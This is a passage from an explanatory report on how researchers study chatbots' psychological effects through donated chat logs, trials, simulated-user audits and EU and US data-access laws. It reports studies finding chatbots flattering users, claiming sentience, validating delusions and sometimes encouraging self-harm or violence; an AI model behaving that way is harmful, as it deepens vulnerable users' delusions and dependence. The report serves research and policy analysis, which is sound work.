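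The coalition has less power over researchers than a company does. It can't withhold ChatGPT's usage logs or block tests of a new feature, so a researcher who falls out with it can carry on working. But its supporters' interests belong in a paper's disclosures as much as a company's do. Springer Nature already asks for them, since its policy's examples of non-financial interests include advisory roles and work as an expert witness. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked only for ties to companies, so their study doesn't measure how often researchers declare ties to campaigners.

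The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) presents the agenda as a way to address AI's psychological harms, although the organisation has dropped the word "harms" from its name. The coalition's literature review, which it plans to keep updating, will be a good place to look for bias. If the coalition reads trials that find no significant harm as carefully as trials that do, researchers will have less reason to fear reporting that they found none.

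## What can be learned without a company's cooperation?

Researchers can learn much more from someone's account of harm if the person also shares the conversations. ChatGPT users can export their chat histories and give them to researchers. This is called *data donation*, and it doesn't require the developer's permission.

### Chat logs from people who report harm

For their March 2026 study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. They advertised a chat-log upload form on social media and in public announcements from September 2025 to January 2026. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some participants. The final 19 participants had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

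The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as the user expressing suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted.

The codes for sycophancy, which cover summarising what the user said as well as flattery, applied to more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long, but this may be because people already absorbed in a chatbot both write such messages and keep talking. In response to suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time and encouraged or enabled self-harm 10% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged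 violent thoughts, 33% and 17%. The lower one may be an error, because it matches the figure for discouraging violence.

To check Gemini's labels, team members labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini matched their majority label 78% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.57 overall but only 0.08 for the label about chatbots misrepresenting their abilities. Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 for violent thoughts, which removed false alarms but could not recover messages that Gemini had missed.

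None of this gives a rate of harm among all users. The researchers would have received much the same 19 logs whether a thousand people had such experiences or a million, and they kept only logs that showed evidence of delusions. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't check whether ChatGPT is just as sycophantic with people who stay well. If it is, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 became delusional.

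The study used no company data, but Moore and colleagues disclose a financial gift from OpenAI and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models.

### Accounts gathered by a support group

The Human Line Project also collects written accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of them at King's College London. Of these, 95 were about the writer and 90 were about someone else, usually a relative or partner.

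The group removed identifying details before transferring the accounts under a data sharing agreement with the university. The agreement allowed the researchers to use the accounts only for this non-commercial study. The group received no fee, and no payment depended on the findings. Researchers at King's did the coding and analysis independently. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

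The raters judged that 102 accounts (55%) described delusional beliefs, and that the chatbot validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all accounts, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four people described someone else's death by suicide. The raters often had to interpret a few sentences written months later. The first two raters agreed about delusions only 71% of the time (kappa 0.52) before the third stepped in.

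These percentages describe only people who came forward, and they vary greatly depending on who was writing. The published figures imply that 76 of the 90 accounts about someone else mentioned isolation, compared with 29 of the 95 first-hand accounts. Relatives may come forward about the worst cases, or notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't recognise. The form for relatives also asked directly about isolation.

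Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. The timing fits the worry about memory, but user growth could produce the same pattern.

Relying on a support group raises some of the same questions as relying on a company. The Human Line Project runs the form and removed the identifying details, and outsiders can't read the original accounts. Its chief executive, Etienne Brisson, is a co-author who helped prepare the data and edit the paper. The group exists to help people harmed by AI, so it has an interest in showing that the harm is real, although it has much less money at stake than OpenAI. The two studies may also include some of the same people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

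### Conversations from ordinary users

Researchers get a fairer picture if they recruit chatbot users whether or not the chatbot has harmed them. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 766 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants donated 187,093 conversations and filled in a questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

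| | Fewer symptoms (571 people) | Moderate or worse symptoms (195 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Health-related exchanges in which ChatGPT suggested a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% |

These are correlations, and depression could easily lead people to talk to ChatGPT at night. A language model also supplied many of the labels, which nobody has validated as clinical measures. But the study shows that a chat log can reveal little about a person's health. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify people with moderate or worse symptoms from their language alone, only 34% of the people their best model flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample.

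Most people don't want to hand over their chats. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes another project with the same entry requirements, in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. Conversations with companion chatbots are even harder to collect. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 167 of 303 surveyed Replika and Character.AI users agreed to donate, and only 130 provided usable transcripts. People with the most painful conversations may be the least willing to share them.

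A donated chat history can be better than a company's summary because it contains the text of the conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The files recorded when each message was sent and which model replied, so a researcher could see when a donor moved from one version to the next.

Companies that specialise in buying data can supply larger samples. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used conversations from 2,626 US users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The researchers, who work for a consultancy, got the conversations through Measure Protocol, which pays people who agree to share their histories. The text came without names or other direct identifiers. The study examined when answers about health and money confuse people, not whether chatbots harm them, but Measure Protocol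 could supply data on dependence if it also surveyed the people who share their histories.

The donors agreed to this and were paid, but their partners, children and friends did neither, and the paper's ethics section doesn't mention them. Removing a donor's name does little to protect a sister whose miscarriage and employer appear in the same conversation. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that long histories may identify people even after researchers have removed the obvious details. Asking permission from everyone a donor mentions isn't practical, but researchers can reduce the risk by paraphrasing quotations and by analysing the text on their own computers, as *From Reliance to Overreliance* did.

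### Trials with a research chatbot

Researchers can find out what causes harm by supplying the chatbot themselves and assigning its features at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In their study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Because anyone can download Llama, the team could alter its internal calculations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship, at five strengths. They also randomized whether it remembered past conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

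The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations suggests that any average effect was very small. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. OpenAI and MIT's trial did not vary memory.

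People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who talked about personal matters for a month were no worse off, and those who talked about politics were better off. This suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

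*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with other people. The trial also had a group without AI, but this result compares the two chatbots, so it shows the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using a chatbot.

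Companies sometimes use the same design. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, recruited 992 people through Prolific for five days of conversations with or without personalisation. Most changes over time came from repeated use, although memory and other personal information affected how people sought advice and shared information. Google has a chatbot with a huge number of users, but a university could have run this trial. Lujain Ibrahim, who led the sycophancy trial from Oxford, also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which shows that researchers who run a study independently of companies may not stay independent.

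Few psychologists can build a chatbot for every experiment. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) describes free software that handles much of the setup. Researchers choose a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or run one on their own computers. They write its instructions, schedule the conversations and assign participants to different versions. The software records which model and instructions produced each reply. It is still in early testing and has not yet produced results on wellbeing.

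Studies that use a research chatbot could miss harms caused by the consumer product, because the two differ. ChatGPT comes with OpenAI's own instructions, memory and safety filters, none of which researchers can fully copy. Cloze also adds safety rules that researchers can't remove. These protect participants, but they may block the kinds of replies that harm people using other chatbots. Trial participants also chat on a schedule, whereas someone whose partner has just left may talk to ChatGPT until morning. Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval is narrow, but it applies only to using a fairly small model for a few minutes a day.

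### Simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically assign a person with psychosis to a chatbot that might encourage a delusion, but they can have a language model play the vulnerable user in conversations with the chatbot being tested. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SIM-VAIL that does this. The researchers created 30 characters by combining five conditions, such as mania and depression, with six aims, such as seeking approval for something risky. Each character had three conversations with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

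Scores were highest with simulated psychosis and mania, and rose as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok. The researchers also went back to the point where a conversation had turned bad and replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one. Its later replies were safer too, which is evidence about how these conversations escalate.

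Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated slightly better with the automated scores (0.49) than with each other (0.41). This supports using the scores to compare models, but it also shows how much experts disagree about a single reply.

The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores can't show how often ChatGPT fails with ordinary users. Nor can they show how people feel afterwards, since a simulated user has no wellbeing to measure. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the models through the interface for software developers, which lacks the memory and extra safeguards of the consumer apps.

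One comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, but Claude models had played the users and done the scoring. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score worsened from 1.0 to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues say this was still better than the next best model's 3.0, but that 3.0 came from the original test with Claude as judge. A fair comparison would require retesting every model with the new judge.

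The study isn't independent of industry either. Microsoft AI paid for the clinicians' ratings, and one of the two lead researchers works there while the other is a paid consultant. They disclose this. All nine models came from five of Microsoft's competitors.

### A year of public posts

People's public posts can sometimes show what happens over a year, which trials lasting a few weeks can't. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar earlier posts and activity. Some of the comparison users discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, some discussed voice assistants, and some had not posted about AI assistants at all.

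This is a *quasi-experiment*, which imitates a trial but lacks random assignment. The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If lonely posts rose by 3 percentage points among Replika users and by 2 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 1 point.

Language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more among Replika users than in any of the comparison groups. The estimates were 0.4 to 0.6 for loneliness and 0.6 to 1.4 for suicidal thoughts, apparently in percentage points. A simpler comparison put the rise in lonely language at 63% to 106%, a far more alarming figure because few posts contained such language to begin with. On the positive side, Replika users also wrote more about other people.

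Matching can't account for a sudden breakup or bereavement that leads someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts. The researchers also use a person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, though it may come months after the person starts using the app. Part of the effect could come from the forums themselves, because the researchers collected each person's whole Reddit history and Replika forums are a natural place to talk about being lonely. Repeating the analysis without those forum posts would be a simple check.

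Surveys have different weaknesses, so agreement between the two adds some credibility. *Living with AI Companions* found that people who used Character.AI more for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing about a year later, partly because they spent less time with other people. The result was similar when the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. But many participants dropped out of the survey, and neither study assigned anyone at random.

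### Which questions still need the developer?

Outsiders can measure common behaviour well. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that 8% of participants in a sample chosen to resemble the UK population used AI for companionship or emotional support every week. Rare harms are much harder to measure. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a survey of 2,028 users would include one or two of them, and they might be too ill to answer.

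Design changes are hard to study from outside for a different reason. If a developer gives a feature to some users before others, comparing the two groups can come close to an experiment, but outsiders don't know who got it first.

| Method | Prevalence | Cause | Mechanism | Long-term effect | Effect of a design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and accounts from people who report harm | Needs developer | No | Detailed clues | Only for people already harmed | Needs developer |
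| Logs from paid volunteers | Common behaviour only; rare harms need developer | No | Clues | Possible with repeated surveys | Needs developer |
| Representative surveys | Common experiences only; rare harms need developer | No | Weak clues | Correlations | Needs developer |
| Paying people to give up chatbots | No | Yes, for the product as a whole | Weak clues | Weeks so far | Needs developer |
| Trials with a research chatbot | No | Yes, for that chatbot | Yes | Weeks so far | Yes in the research chatbot; live product needs developer |
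| Simulated users | No | Only for the chatbot's replies | Only the chatbot's side | No | Replies only; consumer app needs developer |
| Public posts | No | Suggestive | Weak clues | Suggestive, over about a year | Needs developer |

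## Does Europe's right of access to data reach chatbots?

Outsiders can't see a developer's safety flags or find out which accounts received a new feature first. The European Union's Digital Services Act can make some companies hand over records like these. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services as *very large online platforms* or *very large online search engines*. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, researchers should be able to request ChatGPT data under the Act, but it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Act covers. So far, nobody appears to have received private data from any company this way.

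### Public and private data

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two kinds of access. Paragraph 12 lets academics and researchers at non-profits ask a company directly for data that are already public on its service, such as posts. Under paragraph 4, only *vetted researchers*, those a regulator has approved for a particular project, can request data the company keeps private.

Public data will be of little use for studying chatbots' psychological effects. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that paragraph 12 covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That might include conversations people have chosen to publish, but few people publish conversations about their loneliness.

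Research under Article 40 must concern *systemic risks*, the Act's term for certain serious harms that very large services may cause. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, quotes the Act's list of these risks, which includes harm to elections, public health and children, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Vetted researchers can also study whether a company's remedies work, so a team could ask for the records behind OpenAI's claim that an update cut unwanted replies about emotional reliance.

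According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers who apply must be independent from commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and be able to keep the data secure. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The organisation can be anywhere in the world, so the MIT Media Lab could apply.

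These conditions leave some gaps. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers disclose the funding of the project they want the data for. On that wording, a psychologist with an old OpenAI grant for a different project wouldn't have to mention it, although a regulator might still ask about it when judging independence. The independence rule covers only commercial interests, so it probably wouldn't exclude an academic who works closely with a campaigning group.

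### One request from start to finish

The detailed procedure comes from a *delegated act*, a set of rules the Commission adopts to supplement a law. This act has been in force since 29 October 2025. Suppose a psychologist at a German university wants private data from a company whose European base is in Ireland.

A researcher first has to consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If not, she applies through an online portal, listing the data she wants and showing that they are necessary and proportionate to her research question. For personal data, she must also show that she complies with European privacy law, which often means writing a formal risk assessment.

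Every EU country has a *Digital Services Coordinator*, the regulator that supervises the Act there. The psychologist can apply to the German coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, or she can apply to Coimisiún na Meán directly. Coimisiún na Meán expects many applications and encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator. It makes the decision either way, because the company is based in Ireland.

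The Irish coordinator then has 80 working days from the application to either send the company a *reasoned request*, a formal demand that specifies the data and how the researcher will access them, or tell her why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and gives a new date.

The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing the data would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions of access. The coordinator decides on the changes within another 15 days. If the company still objects, it can ask for mediation, but the coordinator may decline and isn't bound by the outcome.

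In *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, Van de Kerkhof (2025) adds up the time limits and finds that the process can take 150 working days, or about seven months, before any extensions. This includes up to 40 working days for mediation. A researcher on a short contract might get the data after her funding has ended.

The company may send the researcher the data, or she may have to analyse them in a secure research environment that the company or a third party runs. She can propose the method of access, but the coordinator chooses it. She then has to publish her results.

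The portal also publishes an overview of each reasoned request, including any amendments. Readers could compare these overviews with the published papers and count the projects that never led to a paper, much as Turner and colleagues did with antidepressant trials.

### What the company can still control

Under Meta's voluntary terms, the company decides which purposes to approve and can end access for any reason. Under Article 40, the coordinator chooses the researchers and questions. The company shouldn't restrict which software researchers use or make them delete data unless the coordinator requires it. The procedure doesn't include a company review of manuscripts.

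The company still knows far more than anyone else about what data exist. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, but these don't have to be complete. Researchers may request data that aren't listed, which Van de Kerkhof compares to ordering dishes that aren't on a restaurant's menu without knowing what the kitchen has. At a conference in September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*.

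The catalogues should cover the risks that each company identifies in its yearly risk assessment. If OpenAI's assessment barely covers emotional dependence, its catalogue may also omit data on it. A researcher could still request such data but would have to guess what the company has. Van de Kerkhof notes that if the company replied that the data didn't exist, neither the researcher nor the coordinator would have much opportunity to check.

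The law never defines "data", so its meaning is open to dispute. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies narrow it to predefined, anonymised totals. On that reading, a psychologist might receive the number of late-night conversations in each country but none of the conversations. It is also unclear whether the law covers *inferred data*, meaning what a company works out about people from their behaviour. This includes flags for emotional attachment, which may be the records most needed to study dependence.

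The company's own staff still extract the records. They should supply codebooks, which explain each variable, and changelogs, which list what changed and when. That would prevent some mistakes, but a codebook wouldn't have shown that half of US users were missing from Facebook's link data. Researchers could check for a similar error by asking for a count of users and comparing it with the number the company reports publicly.

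Article 40 also gives researchers no power over the product, so they can't make OpenAI turn memory off for randomly chosen users. If OpenAI has already run such a test, a vetted researcher could ask for the results, but she would first have to know or guess that the test had happened. Researchers did ask for access to companies' product tests while the rules were being drafted.

### The first year

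The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives the latest official count. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications for data and were still assessing them. Most concerned social media, with topics including illegal content, advertising and AI features. OpenAI's first mental health grants drew far more applications, perhaps because applying for data takes a lot of work and successful applicants get no money.

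At the roundtable on the same day, the Commission and coordinators met with the companies to prepare for the first requests. The companies described their work on data catalogues, and everyone said they were willing to cooperate. Germany's coordinator received eight applications by the end of 2025, but researchers withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, dated 16 September, coordinators had approved no applications for private data. Eighty working days from 19 May ends in early or mid-September, even allowing for public holidays, so all 49 applicants should have had a decision or a notice of delay by the time of the talk. Coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. Some of this is understandable in a new system that handles sensitive data, and the first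 applications may have been incomplete.

On 4 September, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was already using vetted access to study the AI summaries in Google's search results. They may have been describing an application that was still pending. The official figures show no approvals and no data delivered, but they stop in May, so they don't settle the question.

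The Commission has taken more action over public data.

| Company | Action over researchers' access to public data |
|---|---|
| X | Preliminary finding of a breach in July 2024; fine of €120 million in December 2025, which also covered other breaches |
| AliExpress | Binding commitments in June 2025 |
| Meta | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |

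A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides. PPC Land's list of fines through August 2026 includes none for Meta or TikTok.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a company has good reason to comply eventually. But the Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. It fined Temu, an online marketplace, almost exactly two years after designating it, for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. If a dispute over ChatGPT took as long, the decision would come in August 2028.

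### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". The results can be in any format, not only a list of links. ChatGPT can search the web and does so automatically when a question needs it, so users no longer have to select a search mode. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) adds in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT.

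OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold. The Commission published the figure without endorsing OpenAI's method. The figure counts only people who used search, so ChatGPT's full European audience is probably larger.

Designation gave OpenAI four months to comply with the stricter rules. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027. OpenAI's European base is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on requests for its data.

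### Does the law cover every conversation?

If the law covers only ChatGPT's search function, researchers may not be able to get the conversations most relevant to dependence. Someone who writes to ChatGPT about a divorce at two in the morning, for example, usually isn't using it to search the web.

The Commission's wording favours a broader reading. It designated ChatGPT, which it called a "hybrid service", and did not name ChatGPT search as a separate product. It also said it could investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system". The Act also requires a company to assess risks from its related systems, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of them.

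There are also reasons to read the designation narrowly. ChatGPT qualifies only because it can search, and the 159.1 million are search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging. Likewise, it designated WhatsApp because of how many people use Channels, a feature for broadcasting messages to the public.

The broader reading seems stronger to the extent that ChatGPT's functions are harder to separate than WhatsApp's. Suppose a user talks about loneliness for 40 minutes and then asks for walking groups nearby. Only the request for walking groups triggers a search, but the same model answers everything, and what the user said earlier may affect which groups it suggests. Giving researchers only that request would make little sense if they were studying the user's wellbeing.

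A regulator might compromise by treating memory as a related system, since it can shape the answers to searches, while still excluding conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web. Researchers could then find out how memory affects searches but not how it affects someone who confides in ChatGPT every night.

In *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, Hoeijmakers (2026) examined the designation the day after it was made, before the Commission had published its detailed decision. He thought it unclear exactly which functions and subscription plans the designation covered. When someone requests data about ordinary conversations, a coordinator will probably have to decide whether they are covered, and OpenAI could then object.

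### Companion apps and other chatbots

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are not among them. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, September 2025) places standalone chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone".

Article 40 would cover a companion app only if it had 45 million monthly users in the EU and counted as either a search engine or an online platform, meaning a service through which users spread content to the public. Replika's private conversations don't fit either category well. Character.AI has a better claim to be a platform because users can create characters for other people to talk to, but it would still need enough users. An app with five million European users would fall outside Article 40, even if it caused more dependence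 than ChatGPT.

Claude is also not covered for now. The search engine category contains only ChatGPT, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies whose services have search or recommendation features and a large European audience to expect designation. An assistant like Claude could therefore come under the law if enough Europeans used it.

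The law treats a chatbot differently when it is part of a designated service. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The law's reach therefore depends partly on where a company puts its chatbot, even though placement has little to do with how the chatbot makes people feel.

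These limits also make it hard to compare products. A team that wanted to know whether memory increases users' dependence more in ChatGPT or in Claude could use Article 40 only for ChatGPT, and would need Anthropic's voluntary help to study Claude.

### A request for data on emotional dependence

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to study whether ChatGPT's memory makes people more dependent. It asks for records from a random sample of one million adult users in the EU, covering the six months before and after memory became available on each account.

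| Data | Why the team needs them | Where the request could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Times and lengths of conversations | To measure heavy and late-night use | OpenAI may argue that the law covers only searches |
| Dates when memory was on or off | To compare use before and after | OpenAI may argue that memory isn't part of the search service |
| Model version behind each reply | To separate the effects of memory from those of model updates | The records may be hard to interpret without a good changelog |
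| Labels for emotional reliance | To identify users who may be dependent | The law may not cover inferred data, or OpenAI may not have kept the labels |
| Text from a small sample of users | To check whether the labels are right | The text is highly sensitive and mentions other people |
| Results of OpenAI's own tests of memory | To see what happened in a randomized comparison | The team can't know whether the tests exist, and OpenAI may call them trade secrets |

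The team would first have to convince the coordinator that dependence is a serious threat to mental wellbeing. Evidence that some users stop sleeping or withdraw from their friends would help more than evidence that they like ChatGPT a lot. Logs from people who reported harm could provide evidence of the first kind.

A request for the labels should be easier to justify than a request for most inferred data. OpenAI has already published an estimate of emotional attachment among its users, so it can't easily claim to have no way of measuring attachment. But it might truthfully reply that the estimate came from a temporary sample and that it kept no labels for individual accounts.

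At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 1,500 of the million users would have a flag in a given week. The team could ask for times, settings and labels for everyone, but request text only from those 1,500 and another 1,500 without a flag. Clinicians could read the text in a secure research environment and estimate how many of the flags were wrong. Finding the cases OpenAI missed would require text from a much larger unflagged group, which would make the request harder to defend as proportionate.

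The coordinator might also ask why the team can't use donated chat histories, which already contain much of what it wants. The team could make a good case for needing the labels, which are a company's internal records, and could point out that most people don't want to donate their chats. Its case for requesting millions of ordinary messages would be weaker.

Nothing in the table measures how lonely a user feels. The team could survey volunteers and, with their consent, request their OpenAI records, which would ease the privacy problem. The volunteers might differ from other users, but the team could at least check this by comparing their usage with the random sample's.

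If the team applied on 4 January 2027 and the coordinator kept to the time limit, OpenAI would receive the request by late April or early May. Objections and mediation could extend the process until August, and the first applications under Article 40 suggest it might take longer. OpenAI may well have replaced its current model by then. Old records would still be useful if OpenAI had kept them, but conversations that users had deleted might be gone.

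Even if OpenAI supplied everything except its own test results, comparing people before and after they got the memory feature wouldn't prove that memory changed them, because a model update or the arrival of winter could have caused the change. The study would be much stronger if some accounts had received memory earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the users. To check this, the team would need the date each account got memory and OpenAI's explanation of how it chose the order.

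## What would other access laws add, and what could go wrong?

Europe's data access rules don't cover companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried other approaches. A law can require companies to open their records to approved researchers, publish statistics or report individual cases of harm. It can also protect people who collect data without a company's permission.

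The most detailed US proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced on 1 December 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write rules that give researchers access to companies' data. California's SB 243 is narrower than either, but it explicitly covers companion chatbots.

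| | PATA (US) | Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | SB 243 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Law since June 2025, but access depends on further regulations | In force since January 2026; yearly reports start in July 2027 |
| Services | Social platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Services that the Online Safety Act regulates | Companion chatbots, whatever their size |
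| Data | Records for approved projects, plus public statistics | Information for independent research on online safety | Number of crisis referrals, and descriptions of safety procedures |
| Gatekeeper | Two federal agencies | Left to the regulations | None; a state office publishes the figures |
| Penalties | Federal enforcement, as for unfair or deceptive business practices | Left to the regulations | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

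### Access for approved researchers

Under the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), an earlier version of the bill, a researcher at a US university or non-profit would apply to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research and would judge the project's scientific merit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would then decide how the researcher must protect the data. It could require a secure environment or a log of every key the researcher presses.

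The company can appeal if it can't supply the data, if supplying them would endanger security or privacy, or if the safeguards are too weak. Otherwise it has to comply. It can cut off a project only if it reasonably believes the researcher has broken the safeguards, and the FTC reviews that decision. A researcher who receives only some of the data can ask a court to order the rest. These rights are much stronger than those in Meta's voluntary terms.

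But the bill would do little for research on chatbots. It covers companies whose service is mainly for users to interact with other users' content and for the company to show them adverts. ChatGPT's users mostly read text that a model has written for them. *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, PolicyRisk's summary of the 2025 bill, describes the same test. Character.AI, with its user-made characters, comes closer to the definition, but it has only 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The bill might cover a chatbot built into Instagram, since it would cover Instagram itself.

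Congress could fix this by changing the definition, but it would then have to decide what to do about the text of conversations. The bill excludes "direct and private messages between users". A conversation with a chatbot has only one user, so on a literal reading the exclusion wouldn't apply, and researchers could request some of the most private writing people produce. The bill's drafters were thinking of social media and probably didn't intend this.

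The British power could turn out to be broader or narrower, because the Act leaves ministers to decide who may apply, who approves them and what companies must hand over. The power also has the same limits as the Online Safety Act, which was written mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts, so it may not cover a companion app with only private conversations.

### Counting crisis referrals

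SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. Each year they must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and describe their procedures. The reports can't contain personal information, and the office posts the data online.

The advantages of this are that no researcher has to apply, nobody's conversations leave the company, and even a small app has to report. But the number is very hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One refers the user to a crisis line in 90% of them and the other in 30%. The first will report 9,000 referrals and the second 3,000, so the safer app will look three times as dangerous. An app could also report more referrals because it has more users,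 or because its classifier mistakes song lyrics for suicidal thoughts.

The figures would be far more useful if companies also had to report how many people used the app, how many different people received a referral, and how often the classifier was wrong in a sample that clinicians had checked. But because the law requires reporting only about suicide, the figures still wouldn't show whether an app had made large numbers of people dependent on it.

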